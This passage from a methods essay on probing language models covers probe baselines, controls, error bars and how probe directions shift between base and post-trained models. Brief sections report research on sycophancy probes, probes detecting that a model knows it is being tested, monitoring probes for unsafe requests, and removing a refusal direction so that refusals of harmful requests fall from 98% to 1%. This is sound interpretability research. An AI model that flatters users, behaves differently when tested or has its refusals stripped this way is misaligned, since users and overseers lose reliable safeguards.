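Choosing a probe's best layer on the test data inflates its accuracy by an amount that depends on the data. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for properties of words such as their last letter, with 800 examples per task and 12 layers per model. The highest accuracy at any layer was only 0.001 to 0.019 above the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found more inflation in networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical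 activity: 0.034 on average and 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the network's output only because the researchers had chosen that layer on the test data.

Researchers usually split the trials three ways to avoid choosing a probe's layer on the same trials used to score it. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of models that mix up which items in a prompt belong together, fitted each probe on one third of the trials and chose the layer using another third. It then refitted the probe at that layer on both thirds and scored it on the remaining 200 trials. The chosen layer changed with the random seed in 10 of the 16 models. With less data, researchers can choose the layer by cross-validation within the training set, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which also kept paired items in the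 same fold.

In the speech example, suppose every layer's true accuracy were 0.82, the same as the text-only classifier's. With 200 test items and independent layers, the best of 32 would score about 0.88 on average, above the probe's 0.86. Correlation between layers would lower this figure, but layer selection alone could still produce the probe's 0.04 lead over the text-only classifier. The lead deserves attention only because the researcher chose the layer using other speeches.

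### The majority class and recovered headroom

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label. Comparing a probe with it shows whether the probe scores well only because the classes are unequal. An accuracy of 0.86 would be unimpressive if 85% of the speeches came from one party.

To compare tasks with different class balances, researchers can report how much of the available room above this baseline the probe recovers:

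$$\text{recovered headroom} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{maj}}{1 - \text{maj}} = \frac{0.86 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.65$$

Probe accuracy can be rescaled so that 0 means no improvement on always guessing the majority class and 1 means no errors. For numerical labels, a close equivalent is $R^2$, the share of squared error that a regression removes compared with always predicting the mean. AUC needs no such adjustment because its chance level is 0.5 whatever the class balance.

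*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) used this measure to test whether agents trained by reinforcement learning represent the situation they are in. Each task was a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as symbols arrive. The agent, a small recurrent network, could choose some of the symbols and earned a reward if the automaton finished in an accepting state. The agent never observed the state directly, but Allchin knew it at every step and could use it as the probe's label. The test data came from separate episodes.

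Allchin counted a state as recovered if the probe reached at least half of the headroom. In a permutation automaton, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, so the agent has to keep track of the whole history. The probes fell short of the threshold in 86 of 103 such automata, although the same kind of network could represent the state when Allchin trained it to do so. Because any cutoff is partly arbitrary, Allchin varied it from 0.3 to 0.7, and the share of permutation automata in which the probes fell short stayed between 0.75 and 0.87. These were small networks with exactly known states, so the study supports the measure more than any prediction about language models.

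Headroom above the majority class is also a limited measure, because a classifier can pass Allchin's threshold without using a language model. In the speech example, the text-only classifier recovers $(0.82-0.60)/0.40 = 0.55$ of this headroom, enough for party to count as recovered. With the text-only classifier as the baseline, the probe recovers $(0.86-0.82)/(1-0.82) = 0.22$ of the remaining headroom.

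### Text-only classifiers

A text-only classifier uses the same items, labels and split as the probe, but takes features of the prompt text instead of hidden states. It tests for input leakage, where the wording alone is enough to predict the label. Better prompts can only partly prevent this.

The most common text baseline is a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Researchers usually weight the counts by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in most texts, and then fit a logistic regression. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used four kinds of input to predict whether a prompt was unsafe: single words, words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the length of the prompt. The character sequences worked best and became the baseline. Trying several inputs is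 sensible because a probe can easily beat a weak text classifier.

A sentence embedding is a vector that a separate neural network produces to summarise a text. It can capture paraphrases that a bag of words misses, but it isn't always more accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted exam-style questions into six levels of thinking, with chance accuracy at 16.7%. TF-IDF, a weighted word count, reached 73%, and sentence embeddings reached 62%. A probe with 75% accuracy would have been far above chance but only two points better than TF-IDF.

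Baselines can give very different results on the same task, as with the probes in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which classified descriptions into ten emotions.

| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Probe with shuffled training labels | 10.6 |
| Nearest class average, selected layer | 52.1 |
| Probe on token embeddings | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF classifier | 54.6 |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6 |

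The probe's accuracy is 53.6 points above chance but only 9 points above the word-count baseline. A probe on the token embeddings (layer 0) does as well as TF-IDF. The words alone therefore give most of the accuracy, and the model's later layers add a modest improvement.

A probe's margin over a text classifier can be even smaller. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) probed for sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the answers' text came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the probes for Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), the probes beat the text classifiers overall, but the text classifier was slightly better at recognising the steps where a model breaks a problem into parts, because models use formulaic wording for these steps.

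The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about retained information. Acharya and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and tested how much of the signal about a word's last letter remained at the final token. Some of it seemed to remain when they measured the signal above a majority-class baseline. But when they measured it above the best predictor that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and the set of letters in it, the retained share was −0.01, effectively zero.

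If a probe only matches the text baseline, its accuracy is no evidence that the hidden states encode anything beyond the prompt's wording. The hidden states may still contain the information, because the words are in the prompt and the model may well represent what they imply.

The baseline means something different when the prompt gives only a name, as in Shrivastava and Holtzman's sentence about a country. A bag of words can't support a useful prediction about a country that was absent from training. A sentence embedding might do well, because the network that produced it also learned about countries from text. If it did, that would suggest the association is common in written language, which is compatible with the tuned model having it too.

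### Untrained networks

A randomly initialised copy of the model has the same architecture but has learned nothing. Its hidden states still depend on the input tokens, so a probe can sometimes extract a property from them. If the probe does as well on the untrained copy as on the trained model, its score is not evidence that the trained model learned the property.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed trained and untrained versions of a network that designs molecules. For every chemical property, the probe scores for the two versions were within 0.036 of each other. For drug-likeness, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained one 0.586. The probes did not detect the effect of training, even though only the trained network could design good molecules. A researcher who used them to compare a model before and after further training would have found that it retained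 all the information they tested for.

Language models usually show a larger difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for individual components of the hidden state that respond to particular concepts. With chance at 0.5, the average score was 0.801 in Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 in a random copy.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether hidden states show that a model has memorised a text. They trained probes to separate memorised passages, such as a standard software licence, from close paraphrases, and tested each probe on a passage left out of its training. After they subtracted a control, the average advantage was 0.323 for Pythia-70M and 0.188 for an untrained copy, so more than half of the apparent effect did not depend on training the language model. The advantage also peaked in different layers, the first in the untrained copy and the fourth in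 the trained model. Showing both curves is therefore more informative than subtracting one average from the other.

### Shuffled labels

To run a shuffled-label control, the researcher randomly reassigns the training labels, refits the probe and scores it on the real test labels. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores the procedure produces when the training labels have no real relationship to the model's activations. If the original probe scores 0.86 and none of 1,000 shuffles reaches that score, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

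Each repetition with shuffled labels has to include every step of the original analysis, including the choice of layer. In one analysis, Rupa and Andy took the highest accuracy over five layers and counted an accuracy of 0.1 as 0.9, since a probe that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right. Both steps raise the score. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the resulting statistic was 0.929, so a result of 0.90 would have been unremarkable.

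When the classes are unequal, the average shuffled score can fall below the majority baseline. In the speech example, a probe that learned noise and guessed the two parties at random in a 60:40 ratio would be right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, compared with 60% for the majority baseline. A probe trained on the real labels has to beat both figures.

One weakness of shuffled labels as a control is that they remove every relation between hidden states and labels, including those unrelated to the property of interest. In Rupa and Andy's main experiment, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5. They also trained probes to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised, and those probes reached roughly 0.7 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B in the middle layers. With only the shuffled control, they would have counted this difference in wording as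 memorisation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising individual words. For the main task, probes labelled each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, each distinct word was given a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. The hidden states can't encode these random labels as a grammatical pattern, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and recalling its label.

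Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was only 0.1 point more accurate on the real labels, but it was much better at memorising.

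Selectivity can also distinguish hidden states that give probes similar accuracy. Linear probes reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network relied more on word identity.

The control task works only if items recur across the split. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the test items also occurred in training, and let $c$ be chance accuracy. The best possible control accuracy is about

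$$f + (1-f)\,c$$

If no entity appears on both sides of the split, $f = 0$ and the control accuracy is chance by construction. In the speech example, the researcher could assign each politician a random party, but a probe could not infer those assignments for politicians absent from its training data. Selectivity would then equal the probe's gain over chance and would not measure how easily the probe memorises. With disjoint entities, the grouped split already blocks this kind of memorisation, and shuffled labels have to serve as the random-label control. Acharya and colleagues also grouped their splits, by word, but they skipped the random-label control and relied on their word-only baseline.

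The term "control task" has become looser since 2019. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines it as a task that assigns random labels to inputs. This definition omits the requirement that the same item always gets the same label, so an ordinary shuffled-label test would satisfy it. A reader who finds a selectivity figure should check which of the two tests the researchers ran.

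Features other than the entity may still recur across examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would help the model reach the right answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave every state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. The probes beat this second control by 0.284 AUC on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher probing for party in political speeches could control for topic the same way, by shuffling the party labels within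 each topic, such as taxation or health.

Pimentel and colleagues objected to the design of the original control task in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise the training words and guess the most common label for all others, which is not how anyone would label real language. The control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise. Because the two tasks are so different, the difference in a probe's accuracy between them is hard to interpret as an amount of grammatical knowledge.

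### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits a first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the number of bits is

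$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\in B_s}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{s-1}(z_j\mid\mathbf{h}_j)}$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of items in the first block and $q_{s-1}(z_j\mid\mathbf{h}_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_s$ gives to the correct label of item $j$. The total is small if the probe becomes accurate after a few examples and large if it needs most of the data.

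On Hewitt and Liang's tasks, a neural probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.5% accurate on the real labels and 91.9% accurate on the random ones. With Voita and Titov's other method, which counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, the description length was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. The random labels were much harder to learn, which the accuracies barely showed. Voita and Titov also found that description length was more stable than accuracy when they changed the size of the probe.

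For 1,000 speeches split 60:40 between two labels, encoding the labels takes about 971 bits if the receiver knows only the proportions. The further a probe's description length falls below this figure, the more regularity it has found. The text-only classifier's description length can also be computed, and comparing the two may show that one learns faster even if their final accuracies are close.

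### Is a gain of 0.04 real?

A test set is a sample, and another 200 speeches would give a somewhat different accuracy. For independent items, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.86\times(1-0.86)}{200}} \approx 0.025$$

so the 95% interval for the probe's accuracy runs from about 0.81 to 0.91. The probe's advantage over the majority class is 0.26, more than ten standard errors. Party is certainly predictable from the hidden states.

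The gain over the text-only classifier is 0.04, or eight speeches out of 200. Its standard error depends on how often the two classifiers fail on the same speeches. If the researcher treats their errors as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 0.037. Miller recommends comparing the two item by item, which usually gives a more precise answer because both tend to find the same items hard. Say that only the probe is right on 18 speeches and only the text classifier on 10. Then

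$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\left[\frac{18+10}{200} - \left(\frac{18-10}{200}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.026$$

and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.01 to 0.09. The researcher may conclude that the hidden states predict party, but not that they add anything to the words. Nor does the result show that they add nothing, since a gain of 0.09 would also fit the data. With the same rate of disagreement, the test would need about 680 speeches to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.04.

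These figures assume one speech per politician. If 50 politicians had supplied four speeches each, and the probe were either right on all four of a politician's speeches or wrong on all four, the test would contain only 50 independent results and the standard error would be 0.049. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Choo and colleagues handled clusters another way, by drawing whole families of requests at random with replacement and recomputing the score, 10,000 times.

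None of these intervals covers variation in the training data, the random seed or the wording of the prompts. Noël's work on test recognition suggests that wording can matter more than the number of test items, so the intervals are best read as lower limits on the uncertainty.

### Test items that mislead the text classifier

Researchers can write test items whose wording points to the wrong answer instead of adding more ordinary ones. Choo and colleagues did this for probes of three yes-or-no labels: whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. One misleading request mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that the agent should look up live inventory, but the request already contains the number it asks for.

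One language model wrote 220 requests, each misleading about one label, and another checked the labels. The set was finalized before testing. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the misleading label right 79.09% of the time, compared with 61.82% to 62.27% for three text baselines: a bag of words, a bag of words with character sequences added, and a classifier that used sentence embeddings. That is 174 correct answers against 137 for the best baselines. Even if the probes' errors were unrelated to the baselines' errors, the difference would be nearly four standard errors.

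The probes' advantage over the best text baseline for each label varied. They got 13 more answers right out of 73 on whether a request changes the world, 8 more out of 70 on processing, and 6 more out of 77 on outside information. The last gain is too small to be convincing by itself. The probes too relied partly on surface cues, since they got all three labels right on 94.02% of ordinary test requests but only 60.45% of those with misleading wording.

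The misleading requests were designed to defeat text classifiers, so the 17-point gap does not estimate how much hidden states usually add. On the ordinary test set, the probes beat the best text baseline by 8 points on all three labels together. Results were similar for three other models of similar size. The study tested only tuned models, which would not have been trained to conceal what a request requires, so it can't show what post-training suppresses. Its test design would still work well for political speeches. The researcher could collect cases in which politicians use the other party's vocabulary. The text-only classifier should do badly on these, and a probe that still identified the party would be much stronger evidence than a gain of 0.04 on ordinary speeches.

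## Comparing the model before and after post-training

Whether information persisted through post-training depends on what the base model carried, so testing for it requires probes on both models. In the speech example, the probe on the tuned model was 86% accurate. If a probe on the base model reaches 95%, post-training made party harder for a probe to read. If it reaches only 83%, compared with 82% for the text-only classifier, most of the tuned model's four-point advantage over that classifier appeared during post-training.

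Probe accuracy can rise during post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used OLMo 2 7B, which has a public checkpoint from each stage of training. It used probes to test whether the model's activations encoded information from earlier in the prompt that the model then had to recall. Probe accuracy was 0.787 on the base model and 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning. A researcher who had probed only the tuned model might have attributed all of that accuracy to pre-training.

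### What a matched pair holds constant

A base model and its tuned version share an architecture, a tokenizer and pre-training data, and they had identical weights when post-training began. If their hidden states differ on the same prompt, post-training caused the difference. The researcher has to use the same prompt tokens, layer, token position, train-test split and probe settings for both models.

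The chat template is the usual obstacle to this comparison. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their tuned versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. He measured how well the answers separated the two classes using $d'$, the distance between the classes' average scores in standard deviations, where 0 is chance. On textbook summaries, the base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 1.64 with a plain prompt. The tuned version scored 0.68 with the same prompt and 0.27 with its chat template. Comparing the base model with the chat-formatted model would therefore attribute a loss of 1.37 to post-training, although 0.41 of it came from the template. These scores measure the models' answers, but a template also changes the hidden states that probes use.

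A tuned model may suppress information only inside its chat template, and plain prompts would miss this. It therefore makes sense to test the tuned model in both formats and use the plain one to compare it with the base model.

### Refitted and transferred probes

The researcher first fits a separate probe to each model's hidden states, using the same items and labels, and scores these refitted probes on their own model's hidden states for held-out items. The researcher then applies each probe, unchanged, to the other model's hidden states. The test items must still be new to the probe, because the two models' hidden states for the same item can be very similar.

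This gives four scores. $\text{AUC}_{B\to T}$ is the score of a probe trained on the base model and tested on the tuned one, and the others are named the same way. Comparing $\text{AUC}_{B\to T}$ with $\text{AUC}_{T\to T}$ shows how much of the available information the old probe still captures. Comparing it with $\text{AUC}_{B\to B}$ only shows whether the probe works as well as it used to. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives an example where the two comparisons differ. A probe for unsafe requests had an AUC of 0.908 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.897 on a successor fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning, a drop of 0.011. A probe refitted to the successor reached 0.930, so the old probe was 0.033 below what a linear probe could achieve on that model.

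AUC changes little near its maximum even when the classes move a long way apart, so Laubrock converts it to $d'$:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. He then summarises transfer in both directions as a deficit:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(d'_{B\to B} + d'_{T\to T}) - (d'_{B\to T} + d'_{T\to B})\big]$$

A deficit near zero means that the two probes are interchangeable.

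A transferred probe can also fail for a trivial reason. Suppose post-training adds the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to every hidden state. The probe's score becomes

$$\mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{c}) + b = (\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b) + \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c}$$

so every item's score moves by the same amount. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but accuracy can drop to chance because all the items may now fall on one side of the threshold. AUC is therefore the safer measure for transfer.

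Rescaling individual components is more serious because it can change the ranking. Laubrock deals with both problems by standardising each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own means and standard deviations, which leaves only the direction to test. The study of unsafe requests kept the base model's statistics because it tested whether an auditor could reuse a probe without collecting new data. Reports of transfer should state which statistics the researchers used.

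### Measuring the rotation

The cosine between the two probes' directions measures how far the direction has turned:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{w}_B^\top\mathbf{w}_T}{\|\mathbf{w}_B\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_T\|}$$

The cosine similarity between the probe weights before and after post-training is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers often compare mean differences instead, which they get by subtracting one class's average hidden state from the other's.

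A cosine between two vectors is informative only if they use the same axes. Models trained from different random starting points don't share axes, so a cosine between their hidden states is uninformative even when the states have the same width. A base model and its tuned version start with the same axes, and post-training usually changes the weights too little to disrupt that match. Researchers can check this by feeding the output of one checkpoint's lower layers into the other's upper layers. If the axes no longer matched, the hybrid would predict text badly. Laubrock ran this check on 40 texts before combining checkpoints.

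Scaling also matters because a few very large components can dominate the cosine. In one model family, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that cosines between unscaled mean differences ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts it left out. The paper reports these values but does not interpret them. When it divided both models' components by the base model's standard deviations, the average cosines were much steadier, at 0.82 to 0.86 across four families, which corresponds to rotations of 30° to 35°.

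Estimation error also lowers cosines. Suppose each fitted direction has a cosine of $\rho$ with the direction that unlimited data would give, and the errors in the two fits are independent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the measured cosine is then about

$$\rho_B\,\rho_T\cos\theta$$

If $\rho = 0.85$ for both probes, the measured cosine would be 0.72 even if nothing had rotated. Cosines between probe weights, which were only 0.67 to 0.77 in the same study, should therefore be distrusted. The paper treats them as lower bounds on agreement because it did not measure how much two probes on one model would differ. A simple remedy is to fit two probes to separate halves of the data from one model and use their cosine as the ceiling.

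Even a real rotation may have nothing to do with the property of interest. The same study built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt started with "How". Fine-tuning on reasoning text rotated these about as much as it rotated the direction for unsafe requests.

### The spread of scores along one direction

To measure how much a rotation reduces class separation along the base model's direction, which the cosine doesn't show, the researcher projects both models' hidden states onto that direction and compares the gap between the class averages with the spread within each class. If the classes are round clouds of the same size and the direction turns by $\theta$, the gap along the old direction shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$ while the spread stays the same. The transferred probe's $d'$ should therefore be $\cos\theta$ times the refitted probe's.

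For the Llama successor, the rotation was 35° and the refitted AUC was 0.930. The formula predicts a transferred AUC of 0.89, and the measured value was 0.90, so a rotation that sounds large lowered the AUC by only 0.03. Across the four successors trained on reasoning text, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, somewhat more than the 82% to 86% that the cosines predicted. The formula is only a rough guide because real hidden states don't form round clouds.

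Plotting the scores also shows shifts that AUC doesn't measure. The base probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. At the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% on the successors, although their AUC changed by no more than 0.042. A probe can therefore need a new threshold even if it still ranks prompts well.

### What the combinations suggest

The table assumes that the probes beat a text-only classifier.

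| Base probe on base model | Refitted probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model | Suggested effect | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Kept in roughly the same direction | The model may no longer use it |
| High | High | Low | Decodable but moved | The components' scale changed; the prompt format differed; the base probe relied on a cue that has since weakened |
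| High | Lower | Lower | Weakened | The best layer or token position moved |
| High | Chance | Chance | Erased | The information remains in nonlinear form or at another layer |
| High | Low | High | A poor refit, since the refitted probe could have used the old direction | Too few training items or too much regularisation |
| Low | High | Low | Created by post-training or made easier to read | The base model held it in nonlinear form or did not follow the prompt |

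A transferred AUC well below 0.5 means that the direction still separates the classes, but with the sign reversed. A change of texts can cause this even when the model stays the same. Laubrock trained a probe to detect AI-written newspaper text and applied it to short chat messages in the same model, where it tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like ($d'$ of about −0.5). If a researcher changes the texts and the model together, they cannot tell which change reversed the sign.

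Testing the tuned model's probe on the base model adds information when the result differs from the reverse test. If the base model's probe works on the tuned model but the tuned model's probe fails on the base model, the tuned model probably kept the old representation and added features that the base model lacks.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied several of these comparisons to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with its developer's Instruct version and with a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The supervised-only Llama comes from a separate project, Tülu, so it is not an intermediate checkpoint of Llama Instruct.

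They began with where the models store facts. A model saw four labelled examples and then had to judge a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" as TRUE or FALSE. Du and colleagues reran this false statement many times, each time replacing one hidden state with the one from a matching true statement ("The city of Paris is in France"), and recorded

$$\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

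A high value means that the replaced layer and token carried the relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map. The correlation between the base and Instruct maps was above 0.98 on all seven datasets, for both Llama and Mistral. The fine-tuned versions gave similar results, except in one Mistral case where the model called most false statements true.

The correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them, and individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result shows that the same few tokens and layers dominate in both models, but not that the models' hidden states contain the same information.

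Du and colleagues tested what the hidden states contain by moving them between models. Putting a base model's hidden state for a true statement into the tuned model almost always shifted the answer towards TRUE, but moving hidden states from the tuned model to the base model often failed to shift the answer. They conclude that the tuned model can still use the old representations but has developed new ones that the base model can't use. A change in the scale of the hidden states might also explain part of the asymmetry.

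The probe for truthfulness is the difference between the mean activations on true and false statements at one layer, computed on five datasets and tested on a sixth. The directions found in the base and tuned models had high cosine similarity. The table gives the probe accuracies for Llama, in percent.

| Test dataset | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
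| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On the Instruct model, the probe trained on the base model scored within four points of the Instruct model's own probe on every dataset. On the cities dataset, it did much better on the Instruct model than on the base model, so post-training had made true and false statements easier to separate along a direction that already existed. Adding the base direction to the Instruct model's hidden states also flipped its answers about as well as adding the Instruct direction.

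This is strong evidence that the truthfulness direction survives post-training. Refusal is closer to what post-training targets, and the base and Instruct models had different refusal directions. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions. Removing the Instruct model's direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut them only to 95%.

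The refusal comparison is less closely matched than the others. For each Llama model, Du and colleagues chose the direction that worked best, which came from the fourth-last token in the base model and the last token in Instruct. The prompt templates also differed. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. For Gemma 2 9B, the position was the same in both versions, yet removing the base direction only cut refusals from 98% to 87%. But in Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached with the tuned model's own direction. Du and colleagues count this as a failed transfer, which seems too harsh. A fairer reading is that post-training replaced the refusal direction in two of the three families.

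### A perfect refitted score with a rotated direction

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, reports the clearest case of a refitted probe that still scores high after the direction has changed. He compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint trained by GRPO on school mathematics. The probes were trained to distinguish 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length. The best layer's AUC was 1.00 in both models, but the cosine between the two models' mean differences averaged 0.45 across the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.17. The average cosine between their probe weights was almost the same.

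The difference in method could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it, because mean differences and probe weights from a single model had an average cosine of 0.85, well above 0.45. The hidden states as a whole also differed between the two models, with a cosine for the same prompt of 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at the last. So GRPO, or whatever else separates the two checkpoints, changed much more than this one distinction.

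The perfect AUC is weaker evidence of preservation than it looks. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.99, because mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words. The AUC could also miss a loss of separation, since it would still round to 1.00 if the classes had moved from eight standard deviations apart to five.

The low cosine doesn't prove that the base probe would fail either. If the refitted probe separated the classes by six standard deviations, then by the $\cos\theta$ rule the base probe would still separate them by 2.7, for an AUC of 0.97. Finding out whether it fails requires applying it to the post-trained model. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites Nabi's rotation as the reason a probe fixed before reinforcement learning provides separate evidence from a refitted one.

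It is also unclear how much of the rotation GRPO caused. Nabi did not train the checkpoint, and Qwen3-0.6B exists in both a base and a post-trained version. If the GRPO run began from the post-trained version, the comparison also includes the effects of earlier post-training. In a preliminary run, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found almost no change in models trained from their bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their hidden states had cosines of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. The paper left these models out of its main analysis because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes. Model size and length of training could also explain the difference from Nabi's result, so neither result supports a general rule about reinforcement learning.

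### Which stage of training does the work

Most studies with checkpoints between the base model and the final one place the largest change at supervised fine-tuning.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (ICML 2026) searched 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters for directions linked to six moral systems, including utilitarianism and deontology. Each system had its own direction, but all lay in a small shared subspace that tracked moral endorsement. The subspace was already recoverable in the base models, and it changed shape during supervised fine-tuning, not during later preference learning. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that moral directions emerge in pre-training and that post-training selectively rewires them.

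The same pattern appears for a very different property, whether a model is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions for this property across the released stages of two Olmo models. The directions found after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final reasoning stage had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosine similarity with the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter one.

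Behaviour often changes at the same point, as sycophancy did in the model lineage described earlier. Laubrock found that OLMo 2's sensitivity ($d'$) to AI-written text, tested on textbook summaries, fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at supervised fine-tuning, then stayed between −0.44 and −0.46. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the same model's recall failures fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 at supervised fine-tuning, then only to 48 by the end of post-training.

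One exception is the Instruct version of OLMo 3, which became worse at judging chat messages mainly at the DPO stage, where its $d'$ fell from −0.09 to −0.30. Later stages can also change hidden states in ways that a single direction doesn't reveal. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed a Llama-based model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. The effective number of directions over which the hidden states spread fell steadily only during reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than its predecessor on competition mathematics with 16 attempts per problem, but worse with 256.

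Supervised fine-tuning may seem important partly because it comes first in post-training. It turns a text predictor into an assistant, and preference training then usually keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning data can also include answers written by models that had already gone through RLHF, which would pass on some effects of human feedback before preference training begins. Stage-by-stage comparisons therefore show when a change happened in one pipeline, but not whether preference training could have produced the same change.

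Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model removes the problem of order. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* examined one such run, in which OLMo 3 7B learned to write code over 2,400 steps of GRPO. The model's recall of information from its prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while the accuracy of the refitted probes showed no clear trend. The paper cautions that the lack of a trend does not prove the information stayed constant. Refitting at each step would also hide any change in the information's direction, so checking for one would require using a probe from step 0 at later steps.

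## Evidence on attributes: refused estimates, political leaning, toxicity and race

The survival of a truthfulness direction after RLHF is weak evidence about whether models retain information they are trained to withhold, because developers don't train models to hide facts such as which country Seattle is in. Refused estimates, partisan opinions, toxic language and racial associations are better test cases. The main studies of them reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things.

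### Refused estimates

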